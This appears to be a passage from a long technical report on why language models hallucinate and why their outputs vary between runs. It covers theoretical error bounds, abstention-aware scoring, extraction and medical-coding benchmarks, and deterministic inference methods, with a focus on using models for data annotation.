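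To make this exact, let $V$ be the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of plausible errors, $p$ the training distribution and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. The model accepts the set $A$ of statements whose probability is above $1/|E|$. Write $\mathrm{err}$ for the probability that the model produces an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for its error rate on the "is it valid?" task. Then

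$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|.$$

The proof is short. Because the task is half valid statements and half errors,

$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = p(V \setminus A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|},$$

which is the share of valid statements that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the second term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$. The training data contains no errors, so the first term is the total probability that $p$ gives to rejected statements, and $\hat p$ gives them the same total to within $\delta$. Valid statements make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total, since each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

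Suppose a model has to state a birthday it has never seen. It spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, and the model rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies only the valid statements, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both 99.7 percent.

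The full theorem allows for prompts. If $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and the erroneous responses to prompt $c$, it reads

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities are from how often things occur in the data. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be small after pretraining. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by one common factor would improve the model's training score, and ordinary training should already have made such a simple improvement. Later training can make calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore constrains base models, while most annotation projects use products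 that have had further training.

### Facts that appear once

The theorem gives a lower bound on errors only when the validity task is hard. The task can be hard when facts follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule would let a model work out whether such a sentence is true, so the model must have seen the fact.

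To estimate how many such facts a model has not seen, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

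Kalai and colleagues extended this result to cover prompts and training texts that contain "I don't know". For $N$ training examples and a share $\mathrm{sr}$ of facts that appear once, they prove that with at least 99 percent probability

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The correction terms lower the error floor noticeably when the dataset is small. With $\mathrm{sr}$ at 20 percent and $\delta$ at zero, the floor for birthdays is about 18 percent with a hundred million training examples but about 8 percent with one million. The paper gives a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to $\mathrm{sr}$, so one-off facts alone do not force a much higher rate.

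This floor does not apply to facts that appear many times, such as capital cities, or to the titles of most published articles. Invented references are still among the most familiar hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that these have another cause, such as limited model capacity. Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, and a related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly.

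### A scoring rule for guesses

Developers often reduce false statements in later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues think that many remain because of how developers test models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it.

Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to score accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect

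$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $q > t$. With $t = 0.9$, an error costs 9 points. At 95 percent confidence, answering is worth $0.95 - 0.05 \times 9 = 0.5$ points on average. At 90 percent it is worth nothing, and at 80 percent it loses a full point. Ordinary accuracy is the case $t = 0$, where even a one percent chance makes a guess worthwhile.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds an experiment with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.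 When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty.

The scores without the safeguard are perhaps more informative. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The prompt included the rule, which made answering worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence, so these models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

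The experiment supports the claim that the scoring rule determines which method looks better. It doesn't test the larger claim that developers would produce more cautious models if popular benchmarks changed their scoring. That seems likely, but customers may also prefer a model that always has an answer.

### Forced choices in annotation

An annotation project can unintentionally recreate this incentive. Suppose two models label 100 street photographs as lit or unlit, and 20 of the photographs don't show whether the street has lamps. Both models label the other 80 correctly. Model A returns "unknown" for the 20, while model B guesses and gets 12 right.

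| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 92 |
| Unknown | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |
| Score with $t = 0.9$ | 80 | 20 |

A researcher who picks the more accurate model will choose B and add eight false tags to the map. If the form has no "unknown" option, as with the required sentiment field in Usman's customer-support tickets, even a model that would have abstained has to produce a value or break the format. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on the application and the users, which makes it hard to set for a general benchmark. It is easier to set for an annotation project, because the people running it usually know how harmful a false label would be compared with a missing one.

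Kalai and colleagues also have a theorem for questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ options and no way to abstain. It states that

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error rate on the validity task that any model of the same family can reach. This is the version closest to most labelling tasks, because the main theorem gives no positive floor when each item has only one possible wrong label. With two labels, the error rate is at least $\mathrm{opt}$, and with ten it is at least 1.8 times $\mathrm{opt}$. But nobody knows $\mathrm{opt}$ for a given codebook and model family, so the theorem can't supply a number for planning. It mainly makes precise the idea that a model that can't tell right labels from wrong ones will return some wrong ones.

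The argument about one-off facts fits annotation even less well. It concerns facts that a model has to recall, such as a medical code or a politician's date of death, whereas most annotation asks about an item supplied to the model. Kalai and Vempala say there is "no clear statistical argument" for why errors about a supplied source must occur, because one could check each answer against the source and discard the unsupported ones. They add that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in these errors than in errors of recall. Models still misread supplied items, as the letter-counting example shows, but the rarity of a fact in training doesn't explain those misreadings.

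The theory also fits borderline labels poorly, because it treats every response as either valid or an error, while a vague codebook doesn't always determine which labels are valid. Kalai and colleagues mention a related case, in which a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt shows that the user meant landlines, so their definition of an error can't cover this case. An annotation project has the same problem whenever the coders share an understanding that they never wrote down.

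### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers think hallucination has a more fundamental cause than training and grading. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) present a proof that it is mathematically inevitable. They number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the true answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 returns, the true answer to input 2 as something other than what model 2 returns, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. They add that no program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether a given program will ever stop.

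Kalai and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of this claim. They noted that one could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of limited use but would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. It also argues that better accuracy will not solve the problem, since some questions have no available answer.

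The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The proof by Mohsin and colleagues counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including an abstention. If abstentions don't count, the conclusion no longer follows. The proof also doesn't give an error rate, so it would hold even for a model that made one error in a billion labels, which an annotation project could tolerate. Mohsin and colleagues also list right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination, so they accept much of the incentive argument.

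### Fields that should stay empty

A test for invented values needs some items that have no value to extract. *ExtractBench* consists of 35 PDF documents, a list of fields to extract from each, and 12,867 values that people extracted by hand. For every field, its scoring software distinguishes between a value, an explicit null (the field is there but empty) and a missing field. The software counts a hallucination only when the model fills a field that is empty in the reference.

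This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of hallucination. Suppose a loan agreement gives the amount as $500 million, and the model returns a figure that appears nowhere in the document. The software would count this as an accuracy error rather than a hallucination, because the reference field isn't empty. A model could therefore make up many values and still have a low hallucination rate.

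The paper doesn't report separate rates for omission and hallucination. It gives the share of fields that pass, and when a model's output is unusable, all of its fields count as failed. The table combines the results of six models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Claude Opus and Sonnet 4.5).

| Documents | Fields to extract | Usable outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 67% | 56.3% |
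| Sports results | 12 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Research papers | 16 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0% | 0% |

Many of these failures were format problems. The two Claude models failed on every credit agreement, mainly because their service accepted PDFs of at most 100 pages, while the other four models passed 81 to 87 percent of the fields. On the financial reports, models often returned nothing or made punctuation errors that a strict parser rejects. Using each provider's structured-output mode, which should prevent such errors, lowered the share of usable outputs from 51 to 37 percent, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as too complex.

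Unusable output is easy to notice, so the errors that would slip into a dataset are those in usable outputs, where 73 percent of fields passed. The other 27 percent include invented values, omissions and misreadings. They also include long lists that failed as a whole although most of their entries were right. These lists are the main reason for the low score on sports results.

A smaller study examines what happens when the answer is missing. In *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) wanted to extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents. Because the rulings are long, a search step first picked out the passages most likely to contain the answer. It found the right passage only 81 to 83 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the language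 model had to look for a number in passages that didn't contain it.

The team collected passages that lacked the requested value and gave them to Llama 2, a model from 2023. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) cut the 7-billion-parameter version's hallucinations by 47.8 percentage points, so it must have invented a value for at least that share of the passages beforehand. The cut was only 7.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter version, because it had invented few values to begin with. Both figures correspond to whole numbers out of 90 (43 and 7), so the test probably used only about 90 passages. The smaller model invented values even at temperature 0, and the team found no cut-off in the model's token probabilities that separated right extractions from wrong ones.

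The first version of the training data contained 1,120 examples, but in 259 of them the passage did not contain the answer, because the labels came from the full ruling. A model trained on such examples learns to return numbers that are not in the passage. When the team removed these examples, accuracy rose by 9.4 percent, even though the training set was almost a quarter smaller.

### Invented medical codes

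Medical coding fits the theory more closely, because a model without a code list has to recall an arbitrary number. To see when models invent SNOMED CT codes, Born and colleagues tested each of three models in four ways. In the first, the model found the medical terms in a discharge summary, gave the exact position of each and supplied its code. In the second, it quoted the terms instead of giving positions. In the third, it received the correct terms, 50 at a time, and only had to add the codes. In the fourth, it quoted the terms, and a search engine then offered five candidate codes for each. The table gives the percentage of codes that do not exist, with the percentage among distinct codes in brackets.

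| Model | Finds terms, gives positions | Finds terms, quotes them | Receives terms | Chooses from candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 (19.5) | 13.6 (28.3) | 14.3 (38.2) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 (42.2) | 10.9 (24.9) | 13.6 (34.5) | 0.003 (0.02) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8 (55.0) | 17.8 (34.5) | 19.3 (52.5) | 0.003 (0.02) |

Born and colleagues conclude that supplying the correct terms makes hallucination worse, but the table only partly supports this. With supplied terms, the rate is 0.7 to 2.7 points higher than when the models quoted terms themselves. Compared with when the models gave positions, it is clearly higher only for GPT-5.2, and among distinct codes it is lower for both Claude models.

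The prompts also differed in whether they forced the model to choose a code, which could explain the increase. When the model received the terms, it had to return exactly one numeric code for each, with no alternative. When it had to find the terms, it could skip a difficult one, and the prompt that asked for positions also told it to enter nine zeros if it was unsure. The rates may not be comparable, though, because the nine zeros would count as a nonexistent code under the paper's definition unless the team removed them first, which the paper doesn't mention.

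All three models had the most trouble with short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of red blood cells). The Claude models tended to return made-up numbers that looked like SNOMED codes, or real codes that were out of date. GPT-5.2 more often used another vocabulary, mostly LOINC, which covers laboratory tests. For MCV it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for the size of a tumour. A correct code from the wrong vocabulary is fairly harmless if someone spots it, because it can be translated, whereas a made-up number contains no information to recover.

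The models often invented codes for terms that already had a valid one. Born and colleagues checked the 100 terms that attracted the most invented codes in each test. Where the models had found the terms themselves, 50 to 81 percent of these terms also appeared in the reference data with a valid code. A random final digit would be right one time in ten, so the wrong check digits mentioned earlier suggest that many of the invented codes may be near copies of real ones, with the kind of small error that check digits are designed to catch.

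If the argument about one-off facts is right, models should invent codes more often for rarer concepts. Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, which is in the expected direction but close to zero. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a concept's frequency in discharge summaries is a poor guide to how often a model saw the concept and its code together in training. Doctors write "MCV" in their notes, for example, without its code.

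Invented codes were also the smaller part of the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the correct terms, 45 percent of its codes matched the reference, 14 percent did not exist, and 41 percent were real codes for something else, which a check against the official list would not catch. Some of these are surely near misses, such as a general code for a blood sugar test where the reference has a more specific one, and the reference labels came partly from the company's own product.

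Offering the model candidate codes removed nearly all the invented ones but lowered the F1 score from 44–61 percent to 19–23 percent. F1 combines the share of the model's codes that are right with the share of the reference codes it finds. The search step matched terms to full official names and returned only five candidates, and the team did not try to optimise it. A better search would probably recover much of the loss.

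### General hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates for newer models mostly come from tests of factual recall. The website Live in the Future gives spring 2026 rates for one such test, AA-Omniscience: 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly. Both GPT-5.5 figures can be true only if the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model did not get right. In that case, GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6 percent. The website divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but the correct ratio is about 0.65. The site is not an established source, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are better evidence of how much models differ in their readiness to abstain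 than of current hallucination rates.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini had slightly lower accuracy but made far fewer errors, because it often abstained. A researcher who wants to avoid false labels would prefer GPT-5-mini, even though it would leave more items unlabeled.

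Such a rate may not predict how many labels in a new dataset will be false, partly because these tests measure recall, as did the multiple-choice questions about Beijing's cafés and libraries, while most labels depend on reading. A model that knows little about nineteenth-century vice presidents may still recognise an angry tweet. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) note that hallucination benchmarks often cover a single task, such as question answering, summarisation or dialogue. No published study seems to have tested whether scores on any of these benchmarks predict annotation errors.

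The rate also depends on how many items lack the requested value. If a share $m$ of the items lacks it, and the model fills such gaps with probability $f$, then a share $m \times f$ of all items will receive an unsupported value. For example, a model that fills half the gaps will add unsupported values to 1 percent of the items if 2 percent lack the information, and to 20 percent if 40 percent lack it. In the Argentine training data, 23 percent of the passages lacked the answer. This share depends on the documents and the search step, so no general benchmark can provide it.

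Even the ranking of the models may not carry over. One comparison used the same discharge summaries and code list and changed only the form of the request. GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of nonexistent codes when the models had to give the position of each term, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest when they could quote the terms instead.

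## Why identical requests return different outputs

Labels can differ between runs even when the request, the model and the settings stay the same. Part of this variation is deliberate, because most services have the model pick its words partly at random. The rest comes mainly from rounding errors on the server and remains even when random selection is turned off.

### Temperature and sampling

At each step a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

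$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Dividing by a small $T$ widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token becomes more likely, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Suppose a model has to label a street as either "lit" or "unlit", and it gives "lit" a score of 3 and "unlit" a score of 2.

| Temperature | "Lit" | "Unlit" | Chance that two runs disagree |
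|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

With two options, the probability of each label depends only on the gap between their scores divided by $T$. If the scores were 2.1 and 2.0, the model would still return "unlit" on 38 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.2. A low temperature therefore makes the output more consistent when the model clearly favours one label, but helps much less when the scores are close.

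At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. Users can also control the draw by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that SGLang, a widely used program for running models on one's own servers, uses the seed to generate noise, adds the noise to the scores and takes the highest total. The same scores and the same seed therefore always give the same token. Both methods guarantee the same token only if the scores are the same on every run, and often they aren't.

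### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Horace He gives an example with three numbers in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as $10^{20}$ at the available precision, so rounding removes it in the first addition.

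Models usually run in 16-bit formats, where far less extreme numbers cause the same problem. In the common format BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding their sum to 1 gives 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is lost to rounding. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

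Each score is the result of a great many such additions, and a server does not always do them in the same order. To save time, it processes requests from many users together in a batch, which is separate from the batch of tweets that a researcher might put into a single request. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers and two processors. When only one request is waiting, the software splits its sum so that both processors have work, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When four requests are waiting, each processor handles whole requests, and the same sum becomes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control.

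Thinking Machines Lab argues that outputs vary mainly because the result for one request can depend on how many others the server processes with it. On a graphics processor (GPU), multiplying a single row gave a different result from multiplying the same row together with 2,047 others. The server can therefore be deterministic, in that the same set of requests always produces the same set of replies, and still look random to each user, who knows about only one of the requests. A popular explanation, a version of which Thinking Machines Lab quotes from Yuan and colleagues, is that a GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel and the order of a sum depends on which finishes first. But the lab argues that the operations a model needs for generating text normally fix the order of their sums whatever the timing. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same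 result each time.

Timing, or something like it, may still contribute to the variation on some machines. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that one standard routine on an Nvidia H100 gave varying results even when a prompt ran alone. Disabling the routine stopped the variation.

### How much outputs vary at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab replaced the operations whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that those operations caused the variation,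 at least for this model and server.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences also change answers. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

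| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The well-known standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. The comparison between number formats is more reliable, since 32-bit arithmetic removed most or all of the variation for every model on both tests.

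Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual replies change. In BF16, more than 90 percent of the first model's MATH500 replies diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Many of the divergent replies must have reached the same answer through different steps. Others may have changed from right to wrong while a similar number changed from wrong to right, which would leave accuracy nearly unchanged.

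### When rounding changes a label

Rounding can change a token only if the top two options are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a reply gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another configuration, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the reply used "have" instead. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two words' scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have closed the gap. Qi and colleagues recorded a step of this size on the H100, where one token's score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it.

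For a one-token label, rounding is therefore mostly a risk when the model is close to 50–50. A single step of 0.125 turns a split of about 53 to 47 into a tie. Rounding errors can add up to more than one step, but a label with a probability of 95 percent should be quite safe.

A long reply has many more chances to change than a one-token label. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in the changing batches of a normal server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch they rarely agreed again for long, because the model bases each new token on the text so far. If, for illustration, each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a one-token label would change on 0.1 percent of items, but 63 percent of 1,000-token replies would differ somewhere.

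An annotation request has more chances to return a different output when the model writes more text. If the model returns only "lit", the output can change at one point, whereas several paragraphs of reasoning before the answer create hundreds of such points. Most of those changes will affect only the wording. A request with six tweets falls in between, and a changed code for the first tweet becomes part of the text from which the model produces the other five.

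Two results give some idea of how often structured answers change. Qi and colleagues had a model write function calls (short commands with fixed fields) for 188 queries, and two of the calls changed when they altered the shape of the batch. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) used 4,500 medical, legal and financial reasoning problems. Depending on the model, 8 to 16.5 percent of the answers in BF16 differed from those of a 32-bit reference run. This compares two number formats instead of two runs in the same format, so it isn't a run-to-run rate, but it shows that rounding can change final answers as well as phrasing. Repeated annotation runs measure label changes more directly, and the rates vary widely.

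### Ways to make outputs repeatable

Since 2025, several teams have built systems that return the same output for the same request. Thinking Machines Lab introduced the most direct approach, which is to rewrite the GPU's routines (kernels) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes them slower, because the fastest order depends on the batch size. In the lab's unoptimised test, 1,000 short replies took 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26.

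SGLang adopted these batch-invariant kernels soon afterwards. In LMSYS's tests of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode took about 34 percent longer on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At release, it did not yet support models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only part of their network for each token.

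Gond and colleagues object that this slows every request in the batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Their system, LLM-42, first generates tokens quickly but slightly unpredictably. It then recomputes a block of them in a batch of fixed shape, keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one and continues from there. The server had to regenerate about 7 percent of its output with blocks of 32 tokens and 46 percent with blocks of 256, because every token after a mismatch must be discarded. LLM-42 therefore checks small blocks from several requests at the same time.

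A model reads the whole prompt in one stage, which ends with the first token of the reply, and then writes the remaining tokens one by one. LLM-42 makes the first stage repeatable by not mixing requests in it, so only the later tokens need checking. An annotation label therefore needs no checking if it is the first token of the reply.

Two other systems keep the ordinary kernels but control the shape of the batch. One is CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, which processes each prompt separately and then always generates text in a batch of 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy entries. This works well on a busy server, but with only one request active, padding to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than batch-invariant kernels. A proof supports its guarantee, but the test of actual outputs used only 32 prompts per model and generated at most eight tokens for each prompt.

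BlockLock processes prompts in batches of fixed size and gives each prompt a row of fixed width, so the contents and lengths of the other prompts no longer affect the calculation. In Qi and colleagues' tests, its outputs always matched between runs, while ordinary batching produced identical text in only 53 percent of the pairs of runs compared. BlockLock doesn't guarantee matching outputs if the batch size or type of GPU changes.

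Higher precision leaves the order of the sums unchanged but makes the rounding errors too small to matter in most cases. Full 32-bit arithmetic is slow and uses a lot of memory. Yuan and colleagues cut the memory use by 34 percent by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits only when needed, but the calculations are still slow. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the error arises when the GPU rounds intermediate results to 16 bits to store them, since it already does much of the arithmetic in 32 bits. Their system, HEAL, keeps more digits by splitting a number into a main part and a remainder, both of which fit the GPU's fast 16-bit hardware. With HEAL, answers differed from the 32-bit reference on only 0.06 to 0.10 percent of problems on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

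The table compares the costs that the developers report. They used different models, hardware and workloads, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| System | Reported cost compared with normal running | Change that should not affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 34% more time on average | Number of requests in the batch |
| LLM-42 | 2% lower throughput when 1 request in 11 needs it | Number of requests in the batch |
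| CoRun | 33 ms per generation step instead of 19 ms, with 32 requests active | Number of active requests |
| BlockLock (fixed rows) | 5–7% more time in the program vLLM | Other requests' contents and lengths |
| HEAL | 70–120% more time per token | Type of GPU, with rare exceptions |

Estimates of the slowdown differ even for the same method. LMSYS reports that batch-invariant kernels in SGLang take 34 percent more time, while Qi and colleagues found that the version in vLLM, another program for running models, more than doubled the time. Comparisons between rival systems need particular care. Qi and colleagues report that BlockLock is about three times as fast as their imitation of CoRun, but they tested it with only four of 256 places filled, which Zhao and colleagues advise against. None of these teams measured the slowdown for short texts with one-word labels. CoRun's one-at-a-time processing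 of prompts would probably cause the greatest slowdown there, because processing prompts is nearly all of the work.

Only higher precision is designed to work across different types of GPU, and it makes a mismatch unlikely rather than impossible. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. The matrix calculations that make up most of a model's work then gave exactly the same results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. The rest of the model still used ordinary routines, whose results could in principle differ between GPUs.

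The same team found a much simpler cause of variation in the standard template for Llama 3.2, which inserts the current date into the system prompt. A test that ran past midnight therefore sent the model different text before and after midnight. This made up to 37.6 percent of prompts appear to give different outputs on different GPUs. The team solved the problem by using a constant date. An annotation script that runs overnight could have the same fault, and a deterministic server would not correct it.

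### What the user of a hosted model cannot control

All these systems require control of the server. A researcher who labels texts through a commercial service can change only the settings that the provider offers, which for some newer models no longer include temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for customers who use that model through Amazon's cloud, gives 1.0 as the only permitted value. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same limit for the next version, on which users also cannot switch off reasoning.

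OpenAI has similar restrictions. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that a temperature of 0.1 was not allowed, only 1. But GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting when its reasoning effort is "none", according to a table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

On several current models, researchers therefore cannot follow Gilardi and colleagues' advice to label at a temperature of 0.2. The labels may still be stable, because a reasoning model can reach the same label through different reasoning. But researchers can no longer reduce the randomness, so they have to measure its effect.

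The model behind the service may also change. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier. OpenAI lists both dated versions, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and names such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest. As the word "latest" suggests, the second kind of name may later refer to a newer version while the user's script stays the same. A dated name is the better choice for research, but a provider could still move the same model to other GPUs or update the software that runs it. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this could change some outputs, and the user would have no direct way to notice. Such a change, or a new version of the model, could start the slow drift in survey categories that the AAPOR task force warned about.

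When researchers deliberately switch model versions, they may change more than the model. A request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Reasoning changes the structure of the reply, so a script that expects the label in the first block can break. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic also changed how many tokens each effort level allows, so "medium" is not the same setting on both.

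Opus 5 also has an optional feature that passes refused requests to another model. Anthropic's example is a request that its cybersecurity filter blocks. Someone who labels posts from a hacking forum with this feature on could get labels from two models in one column, and would need to log which model answered each request.

Eventually the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI has announced that gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 will shut down on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. AWS promises to keep Claude Fable 5 only until 9 June 2027, one year after its launch. An academic paper can easily take longer than that to get from data collection to publication, so the model may be gone by the time a reader tries to repeat the labelling. Researchers can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. To have a good chance of getting the same labels later,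 they would also need to record the software version, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs.

### Repeating the same mistake

Exact repetition is useful for developing a codebook. If the server is deterministic and a label changes after the researcher rewrites a rule, the rewrite must have caused the change. Exact repetition does not make the labels more accurate, though, because wrong labels recur too. Zhu and colleagues treat accuracy separately and report that HEAL does not systematically change it.

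A deterministic server, like a low temperature, can also make doubtful labels harder to detect. If "lit" and "unlit" are almost tied for a street, the server returns the same label on every run, even though rounding determines which one.

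## Experiments that repeat or vary the labelling request

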